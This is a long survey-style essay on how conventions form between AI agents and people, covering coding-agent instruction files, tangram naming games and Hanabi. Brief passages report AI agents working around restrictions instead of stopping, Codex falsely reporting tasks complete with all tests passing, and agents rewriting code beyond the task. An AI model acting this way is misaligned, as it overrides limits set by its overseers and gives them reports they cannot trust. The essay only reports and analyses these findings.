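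In the largest of these experiments, *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) ran 19,200 ten-round matches between copies of four small models. In half the matches, each agent sent a one-sentence message before every round. Agents switched actions between rounds 63.8 percent of the time without messages and 18.9 percent with them, and average payoffs were higher with messages in all four games.

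Two of the models, Qwen and Granite, account for most of that drop. Without messages, they usually changed their action after every round, a pattern that a partner could have learned to predict perfectly. Messages cut their switching by 83 and 74 percentage points respectively. For Gemma and Falcon, the reductions were 15 and 8 points, and in five of their 48 combinations of game and setting, messages made the agents switch more.

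## Written conventions for coding agents in software projects

Many software projects already have written conventions for agents that have never worked on them. A coding agent uses a language model to read, change and test a project's code. It usually remembers nothing from earlier sessions, so developers keep an instruction file, often named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent loads before it begins. The file works like a standing procedure for one project, so it can cover details of the work that general principles for all agents can't.

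### What the lines do

Suppose a small team maintains a booking program for a library. Its instruction file might include these lines.

| Line in the file | Kind | Could an agent find out without the file? |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tests with "pytest tests/unit". | Fact | Yes, by searching the folders |
| The full test suite takes 25 minutes. | Fact | Yes, by running it |
| Choose readable code over fast code. | Preference | Partly, from the existing code |
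| Begin the message for each change with "fix:" or "feat:". | Convention | Yes, from earlier messages |
| If two agents finish together, the one with the lower issue number merges first. | Convention | No |

A fact saves the agent a search, and the agent can check it against the project. A preference records a choice the team considers better than the alternatives. A convention settles something the team could have settled another way. An agent can often pick up a convention from the project's history, much as a Hanabi agent can learn from records of human games. But it can't learn the order of merging, which means adding changes to the main version, from that history, so two agents without a written instruction would have to guess.

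Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, checked 22,854 popular, active projects on the code-sharing site GitHub in October 2026. About 26 percent of all the projects, and 60 percent of the most popular ones, had an instruction file under one of the two usual names. The median project's instructions were 818 words long. On average, language models classified 53 percent of a project's statements as rules, 30 percent as descriptions and 18 percent as references, such as commands. Zarzycki's own classifications agreed fairly well with the models' on rules and descriptions, but much less on the topics of the statements.

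About half of the projects had a rule about checking work before declaring it finished. Among files with rules about commit messages, 37 percent required a structured format with prefixes like "fix:". Of the same files, 7.4 percent forbade crediting AI in those messages and 3.5 percent required it, so an agent that carries the same crediting habit from one project to the next will sometimes break a rule.

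The file's name is also a convention. From January to August 2025, 74 percent of projects adopting instruction files started with CLAUDE.md, the name Anthropic's Claude Code looked for. Since May 2026, only 17 percent have, and most now start with AGENTS.md, which Claude Code began reading in September.

### Do the files help?

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), the largest controlled comparison, tested four coding agents on 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects. The agents attempted each task with the developers' own instruction file, with a file generated by a language model, and with no file. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 percent on average, and the generated files lowered it by 2 percent, but chance could explain both differences. The developers' files raised the cost of running the models by up to 19 percent, and the generated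 files raised it by 23 percent.

The agents did follow the files. They used a tool called uv an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never when it didn't. They also ran more tests and read more code, which explains much of the extra cost. Project overviews, which model developers recommend including, didn't help agents reach the relevant code in fewer steps.

These results provide little evidence about conventions, because the tests checked only whether the program worked. An agent that ignored the library team's message format would get the same score as one that followed it. A convention mainly saves work for the next person or agent who works on the code, and this experiment ended before anyone else did.

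*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also found no clear effect on success. Claude Code solved 53 percent of its tasks without a context file and 56 percent with one, while OpenAI's Codex went from 59 to 57 percent. With at most 17 tasks per agent, the study could easily have missed a real difference. But when agents narrowly failed, Khatri found design or coding mistakes that no line in the file would have prevented.

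One warning did seem to save time. The file for a project called opshin said that the project's full test suite took more than 20 minutes. With this warning always in view, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per session, compared with 3.7 without it, and finished about a quarter sooner. The result comes from a handful of tasks, and Codex was no faster with the warning. Khatri also cites work by Lulla and colleagues in which instruction files shortened running times.

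Some evidence suggests that concrete rules help most. Zarzycki cites a study of "skills", documents that agents load for particular kinds of task, in which rules naming exact commands or paths produced most of the gains. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) cites another study, in which only prohibitions helped on their own. In that study, randomly chosen rules worked about as well as carefully selected ones, so the content of the rules may not have been what helped.

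A rules file can also make agents perform worse. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), four agents passed 98.2 percent of hidden tests without a rules file and 90.9 percent with one. Nearly all of the drop came from Codex, which fell from 99.0 to 67.7 percent. Two of the rules conflicted on these tasks. One required agents to add idempotency keys, labels that stop a repeated request from taking effect twice, and the other required them to do exactly what the task asked. The researcher had not planned this conflict, and the hidden tests followed the researcher's own reading of the rule.

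### Do agents keep to the rules?

McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested a rule that was almost impossible to misread. Claude Code had to begin every function (a named block of code) that it wrote or changed with the comment "@tracked". Agents did this in 60 to 68 percent of functions in the main comparisons when a configuration file contained the rule, and never did it without the file.

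Adding more text around the rule made no detectable difference. Adherence was 60 percent in a 25-line file and 64 percent in a 500-line one. Moving the rule to the middle or end of the file, or adding a second file that contradicted it, had no clear effect.

The task mattered more, with agents following the rule in 71 percent of functions when they built a new dashboard and 45 percent when they reworked an existing sidebar. Adherence also tended to fall during a session, and its odds dropped by about 5.6 percent with each additional function. At that rate, an agent that starts at 80 percent would be at about 69 percent ten functions later. The actual decline was uneven, since adherence in the dashboard's component files fell from 98 percent in the first three functions to 14 percent from the sixteenth onwards, while in its page files it stayed high. McMillan noticed this pattern only during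 the analysis, so it needs a separate test.

The experiment lengthened the file but tested only one rule. Following many rules at once is harder. If an agent follows each of 20 rules 95 percent of the time, and its lapses are independent, it follows all 20 only 36 percent of the time.

In real projects, by contrast, agents usually followed an instruction either every time or never. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, used a language model to write automatic checks for instructions in project files. They ran the checks on the commits (saved sets of changes) that agents made while each instruction was in force. Of 2,053 instructions, agents followed 54 percent in every relevant commit, 37 percent in none, and 8 percent in only some.

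A researcher inspected a sample of the checks and found that only 71 percent correctly measured what the instruction required. Many instructions had only one relevant commit, which makes a score of 0 or 100 percent inevitable. But among instructions with at least five relevant commits, 86 percent were still at one extreme or the other. If agents mostly forgot rules at random, more instructions should have fallen in between. Agents may never follow some instructions, or the check may always mark them as broken. The method also misses rules such as "run the linter" (a program that checks code for errors and style), because a commit doesn't show whether the agent ran it.

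### Misunderstood, forgotten or worked around

An agent may break a rule because it misunderstood the rule, forgot it, or understood it and worked around it. The finished code can look the same in all three cases, so people often need a log of the session to tell them apart.

Codex may have read the rule about idempotency keys differently from the researcher. In 11 of its 36 steps with the rules file, it reported that the task was complete and all tests passed, but it had passed fewer than half of the hidden tests. An agent that misreads a rule can't find the mistake by checking its work against the same reading. A clearer rule, a worked example, or a statement of which rule takes priority might help.

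McMillan's agents more plausibly forgot the rule, since an agent that writes the comment in its first functions and later omits it has evidently read and understood the rule. A reminder during the session or an automatic check might help. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites a study in which turning written instructions into automatic checks raised compliance from 67 to 88 percent.

Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its Claude models had taken unintended actions during evaluations and internal use, and that in most cases they had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Clearer wording is unlikely to solve this problem because, unlike Alice's promise about the light in Cat and Dog, a restriction can keep an agent from finishing its task, which gives the agent a reason to break it. Software can enforce such a rule directly. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's own project, for example, has a script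 that checks each command before it runs and blocks destructive ones.

### Questions and plans before the work

An instruction file passes information in only one direction, but the agent can ask questions or present a plan before it starts, which makes the exchange more like a briefing.

Agents often guess what an ambiguous request means. *ClarEval* (2026), a test of how agents handle such requests, found that the most common failure in a single exchange was making an assumption without mentioning it. For instance, an agent asked to "clean up" a table of data may delete every row that has a missing value.

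An agent can ask better questions if it reads the code first. In *Ambig-SWE* (2025), Claude Sonnet models explored the project and then asked around four questions. DeepSeek and Qwen models didn't explore first, and they asked an average of 4.5 to 6 questions to get roughly as much information. Some of their questions concerned details they could have found in the code, and DeepSeek's were often too technical for the user to answer. Llama asked fewer than three questions, and they were too vague to be much use.

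Well-chosen questions can improve the final program. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a model trained to ask for information that is relevant to the task and that the user is likely to know. Its questions improved the coding agent's results, while extra questions brought no further gain and could waste the user's effort. *CONTRA* (2026) presents a method that keeps only the questions whose answers would change how the program behaves. With all four agents tested, it identified the key questions better than rival methods did.

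These gains depend on the agent lacking information. Questions would have done little for Khatri's near-misses, where the agents knew enough but made mistakes. Questions also need someone to answer them. In McMillan's unattended sessions, Claude Opus 4.7 asked a question instead of writing code 40 percent of the time without an instruction file and 18 percent of the time with one. The file may have supplied some of the information the agent would have asked for, or it may just have made the agent more likely to start without it.

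A plan shows only the assumptions that the agent wrote down. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) compared what three agents had worked out before coding with a checked list of what they needed to know. Claude Code covered 80 percent of the points about where to make a change, 65 percent of those about how to make it, and only 42 percent of those about constraints and testing. Codex and OpenCode scored lower but had the same pattern. Someone who approved such a plan might not notice that it left out the project's own rules. No controlled study appears to have isolated the effect of approving a plan first on the quality of the code.

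An agent's questions can also reveal disagreements among the people it works with. Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, followed a small scientific team that had an agent ask structured questions, one at a time, before planning an analysis. Three team members once gave three different answers to the same question and had to agree among themselves before they could give the agent a clear instruction. The team reported a clearer shared understanding after such sessions, but the study did not measure whether their analyses improved.

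### When the project changes

A cockpit briefing applies to one flight, so it has little time to go out of date. An instruction file stays in force until someone edits it, even if the project has changed. Lindley and colleagues use the term "coordination continuity" for how well collaborators keep a workable basis for acting together as the work develops. They describe a cycle in which people build a shared understanding, act on it, drift apart and have to rebuild it.

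Their own team at Microsoft Research kept its goals, specifications and meeting records where both people and agents could read them. The team's ideas changed in meetings and in conversations with agents, but people often didn't update the written goals, which the agents consulted first. The store also held 186 meeting transcripts, which made it hard to tell what an agent was treating as current. Keeping more records didn't solve the problem, because someone still had to mark which ones had been superseded. These cases illustrate the idea but don't test it.

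Outdated facts and outdated conventions cause different problems. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) studied three lines in instruction files that had become false when developers moved files. Across 732 runs, agents fixed 22 bugs with each line unchanged, corrected or removed.

One line in the written conventions gave a test command with a folder that no longer existed, and agents ran the command in 78 of 80 runs. Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed about two more actions per run than with the corrected line, an increase of a third. In 19 of its 40 runs, its first check of the fix ran no tests, and the way it had entered the command made the failure look like a success. Agents also followed an outdated procedure for adding a component in about two-thirds of runs, but they never used an outdated location that their tasks didn't require.

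The agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, whichever version of the line they had, because they could see from the project that the folder was gone. But none of them repaired the instruction file, so every later session could lose the same time. Correcting the test command worked better than deleting it. Without the line, Sonnet needed as many actions as with the outdated line, because it had to work out how to run the tests.

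An outdated convention causes no error that would alert the agent. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small projects in which the instruction file prescribed one convention and the code consistently used another. For example, the file might require "print" for status messages where the code used a logging tool. Agents adding a feature followed the file in 90 percent of their choices and the code in 4 percent. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file. Codex rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

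Xu and Wu attribute this to agents receiving the file as an instruction and the code as tool output. Developers train models to prioritize instructions over tool output so that hidden text in a web page can't take control of an agent. Xu and Wu added one sentence to the user's instructions, telling agents to follow the existing code when it disagrees with the documentation and to report each inconsistency. Agents then followed the code in 91 percent of their choices and stopped rewriting it.

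That sentence works only if the code is the better guide. If a team writes a new convention in the file before converting its old code, an agent following that sentence would keep using the old convention. The experiment included only cases where the file was outdated. The instruction to report inconsistencies is useful whichever source is outdated, because it lets the team say which one is current.

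Teams have trouble keeping the files up to date. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a check that found outdated references in 23 percent of 356 projects and notes that files keep growing because people rarely delete old instructions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends giving each rule an owner, a reason, an occasion for reviewing it and a condition for deleting it. Few files are likely to meet that standard, since Zarzycki found that 74 percent of instructions give no reason. Without one, a later maintainer can't easily tell whether a rule still matters.

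Software can catch some of the drift. *Codified Context* (2026) describes a tool that warns the agent at the start of a session if code has changed without a matching update to its documentation. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi tested a monthly audit in which a language model looked for outdated statements. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, a single audit found about half of the known ones, and at least 93 percent of its findings were correct.

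### When the model changes

Teams often add a rule because a particular model made a particular mistake. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recorded 118 agent failures in a personal project, most of them over six weeks, and then replayed five with and without their later fixes. Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed four of the five tasks. In three of those, the old failure did not occur even without its fix. The fourth involved outdated counts in the documentation, and that failure returned whenever the automatic check was missing. Each condition had only three runs, but the results suggest that a new model can make some rules unnecessary while the project's documents still go out of date.

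A rule may not have worked with the old model either. Agents kept predicting that mechanical tasks would take hours, so they were given a rule that such tasks normally take one to five minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still overestimated with the rule in place.

Other written guidance does carry over to new settings. *Hierarchical Skill Evolution for Coding Agent* (2026) reports that sets of written skills developed in one agent program raised success rates by 3 to 7 percentage points in another. In *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), researchers tuned the software around one model, including its tools and memory, and the tuned software also helped with other models. Two rival methods that relied more on text learned from past tasks did worse than the untuned software on a different set of tasks.

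Teams can test a rule by removing it and rerunning the task that prompted it, as Hassanzadeh Aliabadi did. This works for rules that correct a model's bad habits, but it could mislead a team about a true convention. Without the rule, a new model might happen to merge in the right order in a few trials, but however capable it was, it could not work out that the lower issue number goes first.

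## Naming abstract pictures: conventions that form only through use

The library team could write down which agent merges first because it knew that two agents might finish together, but partners can't write down conventions for things they haven't seen yet and have no names for. Psychologists use tangrams, which are figures made from seven puzzle pieces, to study how people come to agree on such names. Many tangrams look vaguely like a person or an animal, but they have no standard names.

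### From a description to a name

In a repeated reference game, two partners look at the same set of pictures. The director describes a target picture, and the matcher tries to pick it out. Each picture is the target several times, so the director has to describe it repeatedly. In a 1964 experiment, one description began as an upside-down martini glass in a wire stand and ended as "martini".

Hawkins, Frank and Goodman (2019), in *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games*, analysed the conversations of 83 pairs who played online with 12 tangrams, each of which came up six times. The partners could write to each other freely, and both saw the result of every choice. In the first round, matchers chose the wrong figure a little over a fifth of the time. Directors shortened a description more if the matcher had understood it the time before, so they were not just getting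 tired of typing. Three-quarters of the matchers wrote at least one message in the first round, often to ask a question, but only 4 percent wrote any in the last.

Several pairs settled on "ghost" for one figure, while others settled on "angel" or "flying". Another pair started by describing a person raising their arms like a choir singer and ended with "choir singer". These names are conventions, just as "light on means cat" is. Psychologists call a name specific to one pair a conceptual pact. In earlier experiments that Hawkins and colleagues cite, such names did not carry over when a new matcher joined the game.

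### Why partners can't settle the names first

People rarely describe a tangram in the same words. For *Abstract Visual Reasoning with Tangram Shapes*, Ji, Kojima and colleagues (2022) collected at least ten short descriptions of each of 1,016 figures. On average, a word one person used for a figure was missing from 91 percent of the other people's descriptions of it. Everyone agreed on only one figure. A matcher can often understand a name they would not have chosen, as the first-round scores show, but the director can't tell beforehand which names will work.

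A name also has to distinguish its figure from the others in the set. "Kneeling man" doesn't help if three figures seem to be kneeling, and partners may not notice the problem until the matcher picks the wrong one. Hawkins and colleagues found that a word was more likely to last until the final round if the director had first used it for only one figure. But 43 percent of the words in the final names had not appeared in the director's first description, although some were synonyms of words that had.

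If the partners could see all the pictures beforehand, they could agree on a name for each, but they would have to describe every picture and check that they both meant the same one, which is what they do in the first round of the game. In many real tasks, they also wouldn't know which objects would turn up.

Partners may learn a little more than the names themselves. *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents* (Ji, Bergey and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which members of 151 pairs separately described 20 tangrams, played a reference game with ten different tangrams, and then described the first 20 again. Their descriptions of those 20, which they had never discussed, became slightly more alike. The increase was only a little larger for tangrams that resembled those named repeatedly in the game, so part of it may reflect a general change in how people wrote their descriptions.

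### People, copies of GPT-5 and mixed pairs

*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of people, pairs of AI agents and mixed pairs. All the agents used OpenAI's GPT-5. Each pair played 50 turns with ten tangrams, and each figure came up five times. The partners took turns as director. On each turn, the director sent a single description, the matcher chose a figure, and both saw whether the choice was right. The researchers did not tell the 109 students who took part whether their partner was a person.

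| Pair | Accuracy, first ten turns | Accuracy by the end | Words per description by the end | Descriptions that only made a comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 6 | 68% |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 56 | 5% |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | About 70% | About 30 | 24% |

The last column covers descriptions that compared the figure to something familiar, such as an ice skater, without listing its shapes. People usually described figures this way. GPT-5 nearly always described the shapes and their positions, sometimes adding a comparison.

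The copies of GPT-5 improved quickly, reaching 86 percent by the second time each figure came up. They did not shorten their descriptions, which averaged 58 words at the start. Pairs of people began with descriptions of 20 words and cut them to six.

When people were paired with GPT-5, they often proposed a short name that GPT-5 did not adopt, and they wrote longer messages than they did to other people. Directors generally stayed closer to their pair's last description of a figure if it had worked than if it had failed. GPT-5 did this when playing with a copy of itself, but not when describing a figure to a person.

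### An instruction to write like a person

Jones and colleagues then tested whether GPT-5's style was the problem. They instructed it to compare figures to familiar things, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them further as the game went on. They adjusted the wording of these instructions in games between copies of GPT-5 until the descriptions resembled those that people write. A description might start as "leaping dancer" with a list of body parts and later shrink to "leaping dancer".

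The instruction changed GPT-5's style as intended. In a new experiment with 142 people, messages in mixed pairs were about as short as those between people, and 53 percent of descriptions only made a comparison. Of the people who played with this version, 59 percent thought their partner was human, compared with 12 percent without the instruction.

Accuracy in mixed pairs rose slightly but stayed far below that of two people, and the partners reused each other's words less. Copies of GPT-5 given the same instruction, however, communicated very well with short, stable names. Long messages were therefore not the main obstacle in mixed pairs.

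Jones and colleagues suggest that partners need to interpret the figures in similar ways before they can build on each other's descriptions. They reached this explanation by ruling out others, not by measuring how people and GPT-5 interpreted each figure. It also doesn't explain why copies of GPT-5, which presumably interpret figures alike, did so badly at first. The copies may have caught up in a different way. GPT-5 can see the whole game, so it can find an earlier description that matches the new one and choose the figure that went with it. People have to rely on memory, which is much harder with a 56-word description.

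The experiment suggests that partners in a briefing can agree on a style more easily than on how things look. GPT-5 can't learn from an instruction to use short comparisons whether a particular person will see a dancer or a bird. The experiment also didn't test a full briefing, because only GPT-5 received the instruction and the partners could not discuss the figures.

### Conversation during the task

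Letting the partners write as much as they liked did not solve the problem in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, by Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026). Directors described 12 baskets, which are also hard to name, and matchers had to put them in the right order. The partners kept the same roles for four rounds.

Pairs of people improved their accuracy from 80 percent to over 90 percent. When GPT-5.2 described the baskets to a person, accuracy started at 85 percent but fell by about 15 percentage points per round. When a person described them to GPT-5.2, the pair started with the lowest accuracy of any group and did not improve, although they wrote far more than pairs of people did. Some human matchers asked GPT-5.2 questions at first and then gave up.

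Failure to agree on names explains only part of this. In later rounds, GPT-5.2 sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order. It could also still read the earlier conversations but not see the earlier pictures, so it had no record of which basket each description had referred to.

When the researchers paired GPT-5.2 with Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5, accuracy in the fourth round ranged from 8 to 63 percent, compared with 77 percent for two copies of GPT-5.2. Each combination ran at most twice, but the lower scores fit the usual gap between self-play and cross-play.

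A follow-up by some of the same researchers gave the models the earlier pictures as well. In *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of instruction in games between copies of the same model. One included the general principle of being informative but concise, while the other explicitly told the director to use fewer words each round.

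Accuracy was high with both sets of instructions, but the models did not form short names when given the general principle. With the direct instruction to be brief, GPT-5.5 used 76 percent fewer words. Its names shrank from about five words per basket in the first round to under three in the fifth, and accuracy was still 97.5 percent. The two sets of instructions also differed in other ways, so the instruction to be brief may not explain the whole difference. The researchers warn that early short names could confuse a partner who sees the object differently, which a test with identical copies would not reveal.

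### Success without names of their own

Two agents can use the same words for a figure without learning them from each other. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, tested for this with 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents and recordings of 42 pairs of people playing a similar tangram game. The agents succeeded in 95 percent of rounds and the people in 99.8 percent.

The researchers built artificial pairs by matching one real pair's description of a figure with a different pair's description of the same figure from a similar point in the game. If partners develop their own names for the figures, real pairs should share more wording than artificial ones.

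Among people, real partners shared wording in about one turn in five, while artificial pairs hardly ever did. Among the agents, 98 percent of turns contained shared wording in both real and artificial pairs. The agents' messages averaged about 59 words, compared with seven for people. Where people might say "the batman", an agent would describe a "lime-green three-pronged crown sitting on a wide, low rectangle with a notch".

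With messages that long, some overlap is almost certain, so the comparison could easily have missed a few names that belonged to one pair. Message length is clearer evidence. Late in the game, people used about 30 percent as many content words as at the start, while agents still used about 90 percent. But the agents had less opportunity to shorten their descriptions. A game ended if an agent gave away the answer's label, and each figure came up less than twice on average, compared with about four times for people.

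A full description takes more effort than a short name but needs no shared history, somewhat like taking down the wall in Cat and Dog. Full descriptions work well between copies of GPT-5, but the low scores of mixed pairs in the experiments by Jones and colleagues show that they are a much less reliable fallback with a person.

### Training models to form names

Ordinary training does little to reward brevity in language models. Two studies from 2025 trained models to shorten their descriptions as a conversation goes on.

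Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, used software to search 2,000 scripts from television series for things that characters first mentioned in full and later mentioned more briefly. They used these examples to train models to prefer the full form for a first mention, because a listener can't yet know the short one, and the short form for later mentions. The models also learned to put a special marker before anything they were mentioning again.

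The test was a word game with four related objects. The speaker had to describe a dustpan, for example, without using the word "dustpan". Over six rounds, a trained version of Google's Gemma shortened its descriptions from 42 to 31 characters on average, and a trained version of Meta's Llama went from 48 to 42. Both also became more accurate. Without the training, models often wrote more as the game went on. People shortened their descriptions further, to 17 characters.

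The trained models also did better on a more practical task, completing answers to questions about official documents. Trained Gemma referred to something more concisely than the original model in 121 of 481 cases and less concisely in 45, and most of the others were ties. But the listener in the word game was another language model, so the study doesn't show how well people would understand the shorter names.

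Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, tested their models with people. They trained a version of Gemma in simulated games, where it produced four descriptions of each target and a second model guessed the target from each one. Suppose the descriptions have nine, seven, five and two words, and the second model guesses correctly from all but the shortest. Training then favours the five-word description over the other three. Descriptions get shorter because fewer words are enough once the partners have a history, not because training compares them with descriptions from earlier rounds.

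The trained model then described sets of four pictures to human listeners. Over a game with photographs, its messages became 41 percent shorter and its success rate rose by 16 percent. With tangrams, messages became 29 percent shorter and success rose by 27 percent. By the fourth time a picture came up, people also responded 52 percent faster to the photograph descriptions and 35 percent faster to the tangram descriptions.

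Training had to reward both success and brevity. A version trained only for success was more accurate with people, but its messages got 7 percent longer during the game. A version trained only for brevity did little better than chance with a simulated listener.

These results are much better than those of the mixed pairs in Jones and colleagues' experiments, but the task was also easier because there were four pictures instead of ten and the model was always the speaker. For the tangram games, the researchers had also used descriptions written by people to train the part of the model that processes images. This may have brought the model closer to seeing what people see in a figure, which an instruction about style can't do. In their 2022 study, Ji and colleagues found that two older image models became much better at matching tangrams to people's descriptions after similar training.

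### What a briefing could still add

A model trained to shorten its descriptions through repeated use can develop names without a briefing, which could not have supplied them anyway. But this training helps only when the same object comes up again. If each object appears only once, the partners have to use full descriptions.

A briefing could settle how the partners will choose names. They might agree that either can propose a name, that they will keep a name once it has worked, and that the director will go back to a full description after a mistake. They could also agree to number the objects, which would have helped people notice when GPT-5.2 described a basket out of order.

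An agreement about who proposes names could matter even with a trained model. Vaduguru and colleagues' listeners could not reply, so it is unknown whether the model would adopt a name a person suggested. Models without that training may be poor at this. In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), people solved a puzzle with GPT-4.1 and, according to Zeng, Paige and colleagues, were more likely to adopt the AI's names than the AI was to adopt theirs.

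None of these experiments tested a briefing of this kind, but one result suggests people could benefit from one too. When Hua and colleagues had 200 people play the word game as speakers, about 36 percent kept changing their descriptions, apparently because some thought the rules required it. These speakers wrote more than the others, and their listeners made more mistakes. A sentence beforehand saying they could reuse a description might have prevented this.

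## Conventions that Hanabi players use without stating them

Unlike partners naming tangrams, who can't predict what the other will see in them, Hanabi players know which 50 cards are in the deck before they start. In principle, they could therefore agree on every convention in advance. But they rely on many conventions that nobody states at the table, and a briefing would have to cover the ones that matter.

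### The odds that hints leave

*The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) gives a way to detect such meanings in game records. For each card someone plays, the method calculates the chance that it won't fit, using only the literal content of the hints and the cards that player can see. The convention gap is the average of these chances minus the actual failure rate.

Suppose Bob knows from earlier hints that one of his cards is red or blue and has a rank from 2 to 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack has reached 3. Bob can see a red 2, a red 3, a red 4 and a blue 3 in Alice's hand and the discard pile.

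| Possible card | Copies in the deck | Copies Bob can see | Copies left | Fits now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Red 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Red 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Red 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |
| Blue 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Blue 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | No |
| Blue 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| Blue 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |

Three of the eight remaining copies are playable, so the play would fail with probability 5/8, or 62.5 percent. The risk also depends on what Bob knows about his other cards. If he knew that one of them was a blue 4, only seven copies would be left, two of them playable, and the risk would rise to 5/7.

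Now suppose Bob doesn't have that second card, and Alice points to the first one and says "blue". Taken literally, the hint means the card could be a blue 2, either of two blue 4s or a blue 5, so playing it would still fail half the time. But if the two share the convention that a colour hint means "play this card", Bob can be confident that he holds a blue 4. Over many such plays, the failure rate predicted from the literal meaning would be about 50 percent and the actual rate close to zero, a gap of about 50 percentage points.

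Fukushima and colleagues proved that the gap approaches zero over many games if the shuffle is fair, players use only what they have observed in the game, and their partners' choices reveal nothing beyond their literal content. If the first two conditions hold, a lasting gap means the partners' choices revealed something more. This could be a habit, such as Alice tending to point to playable cards, rather than an agreed code. The gap doesn't measure how much the choices revealed, because a player who only plays cards that are certain to fit has a gap of zero, however much the partner's hints convey.

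### People and agents on one scale

Fukushima and colleagues applied the measure to 9,017 plays in two-player games between people on hanab.live, and to off-belief agents, which rely more on convention at each higher level. They also applied it to an older set of games in which 228 people played with one of three rule-based AIs. Full and Intentional choose hints according to what they want the person to do, while Outer gives informative hints without trying to prompt a particular action.

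| Who made the plays | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief agents, level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | 1.6 |
| Level 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | 12.4 |
| Level 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | 16.9 |
| Level 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | 19.9 |
| Level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | 21.7 |
| People with people | 31.4% | 5.3% | 26.2 |
| People with Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | 24.1 |
| People with Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | 20.2 |
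| People with Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | 6.2 |

People playing with people took more risk, by the literal odds, than any level of agent, but they failed only 5.3 percent of the time. If they had always played the card with the lowest literal risk, they would have failed 15.6 percent of the time.

People took similar risks with all three AIs but failed more than twice as often with Outer as with Full. The difference also appeared when the researchers compared the same person's games with different AIs. People may have assumed that every hint had an intention behind it, even though Outer's hints had none.

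A larger gap does not mean better play, since level-5 agents average 24.16 points with copies of themselves, while the human games averaged 18.52. The human games came from a community that teaches its conventions, so casual players would probably show a smaller gap.

*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI*, by Fukushima and Puphal, breaks the gap down by situation. At level 5, three-quarters of it comes from playing a card immediately after the partner has pointed to it by colour. These plays should fail 41 percent of the time but fail less than 1 percent. Humans show almost the same gap in this situation, about 41 points, but it makes up only about 45 percent of their total, going by the published shares. The main rule behind these plays is that a colour hint means "play this card", which a briefing could state in one sentence.

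In situations that both people and agents encountered, people were not significantly closer to level 5 than to level 2. Most of the differences between people and agents occur in a few rare situations.

### A hint about one card that means another

The largest differences arise when a partner points to one card and the player responds by playing another. Hanabi players call the best-known version a finesse. H-Group's *The Finesse* explains it using a three-player example.

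1. Alice points to a red card in Cathy's hand. Bob can see that it is the red 4, which won't fit yet because the red 3 is missing.
2. Bob assumes that Alice has not made a mistake, so someone must hold the red 3. He can't see it among the cards that hints have marked in other hands.
3. None of his own cards carries a hint that would fit a red 3. The convention therefore tells him to play the leftmost card that no hint has pointed to, and it is the red 3.
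4. Cathy sees him do this straight after her hint, works out that she holds the red 4, and plays it.

One hint has produced two plays, even though Bob received no literal information about his card. If he had ignored the signal, Cathy would have thought her own card was the red 3 and probably lost a life by playing it.

In two-player games, Fukushima and Puphal found 193 plays in which a person received a colour hint about one card and immediately played another card from the same hand that no hint had ever pointed to. Based on the literal information the players had, 69.6 percent of these plays should have failed, but only 5.7 percent did. Level-5 agents seldom make this play, and when they do, they fail only slightly less often than the literal information predicts. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that off-belief learning may be unable to express such a hint, because it interprets each move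 as if a fixed policy had produced it.

Human records may not teach an agent the finesse either. Models trained to copy human play kept the conventions that people share with the agents but lost those specific to people. Yet the finesse takes only a few sentences to write down. All plays in which a hint about one card prompts a player to play another make up about 4 percent of human plays and 8 percent of the human gap, so a briefing with room for only one rule should cover a different one.

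The rule is also dangerous with a partner who doesn't know it. When people in the hanab.live games played a card that no hint had pointed to, they failed 22 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent predicted from the literal odds. People playing with the three AIs failed 84 percent of the time, compared with a predicted 72 percent. The two groups were different people, though, and some may have been guessing.

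### Blocking one convention, then several

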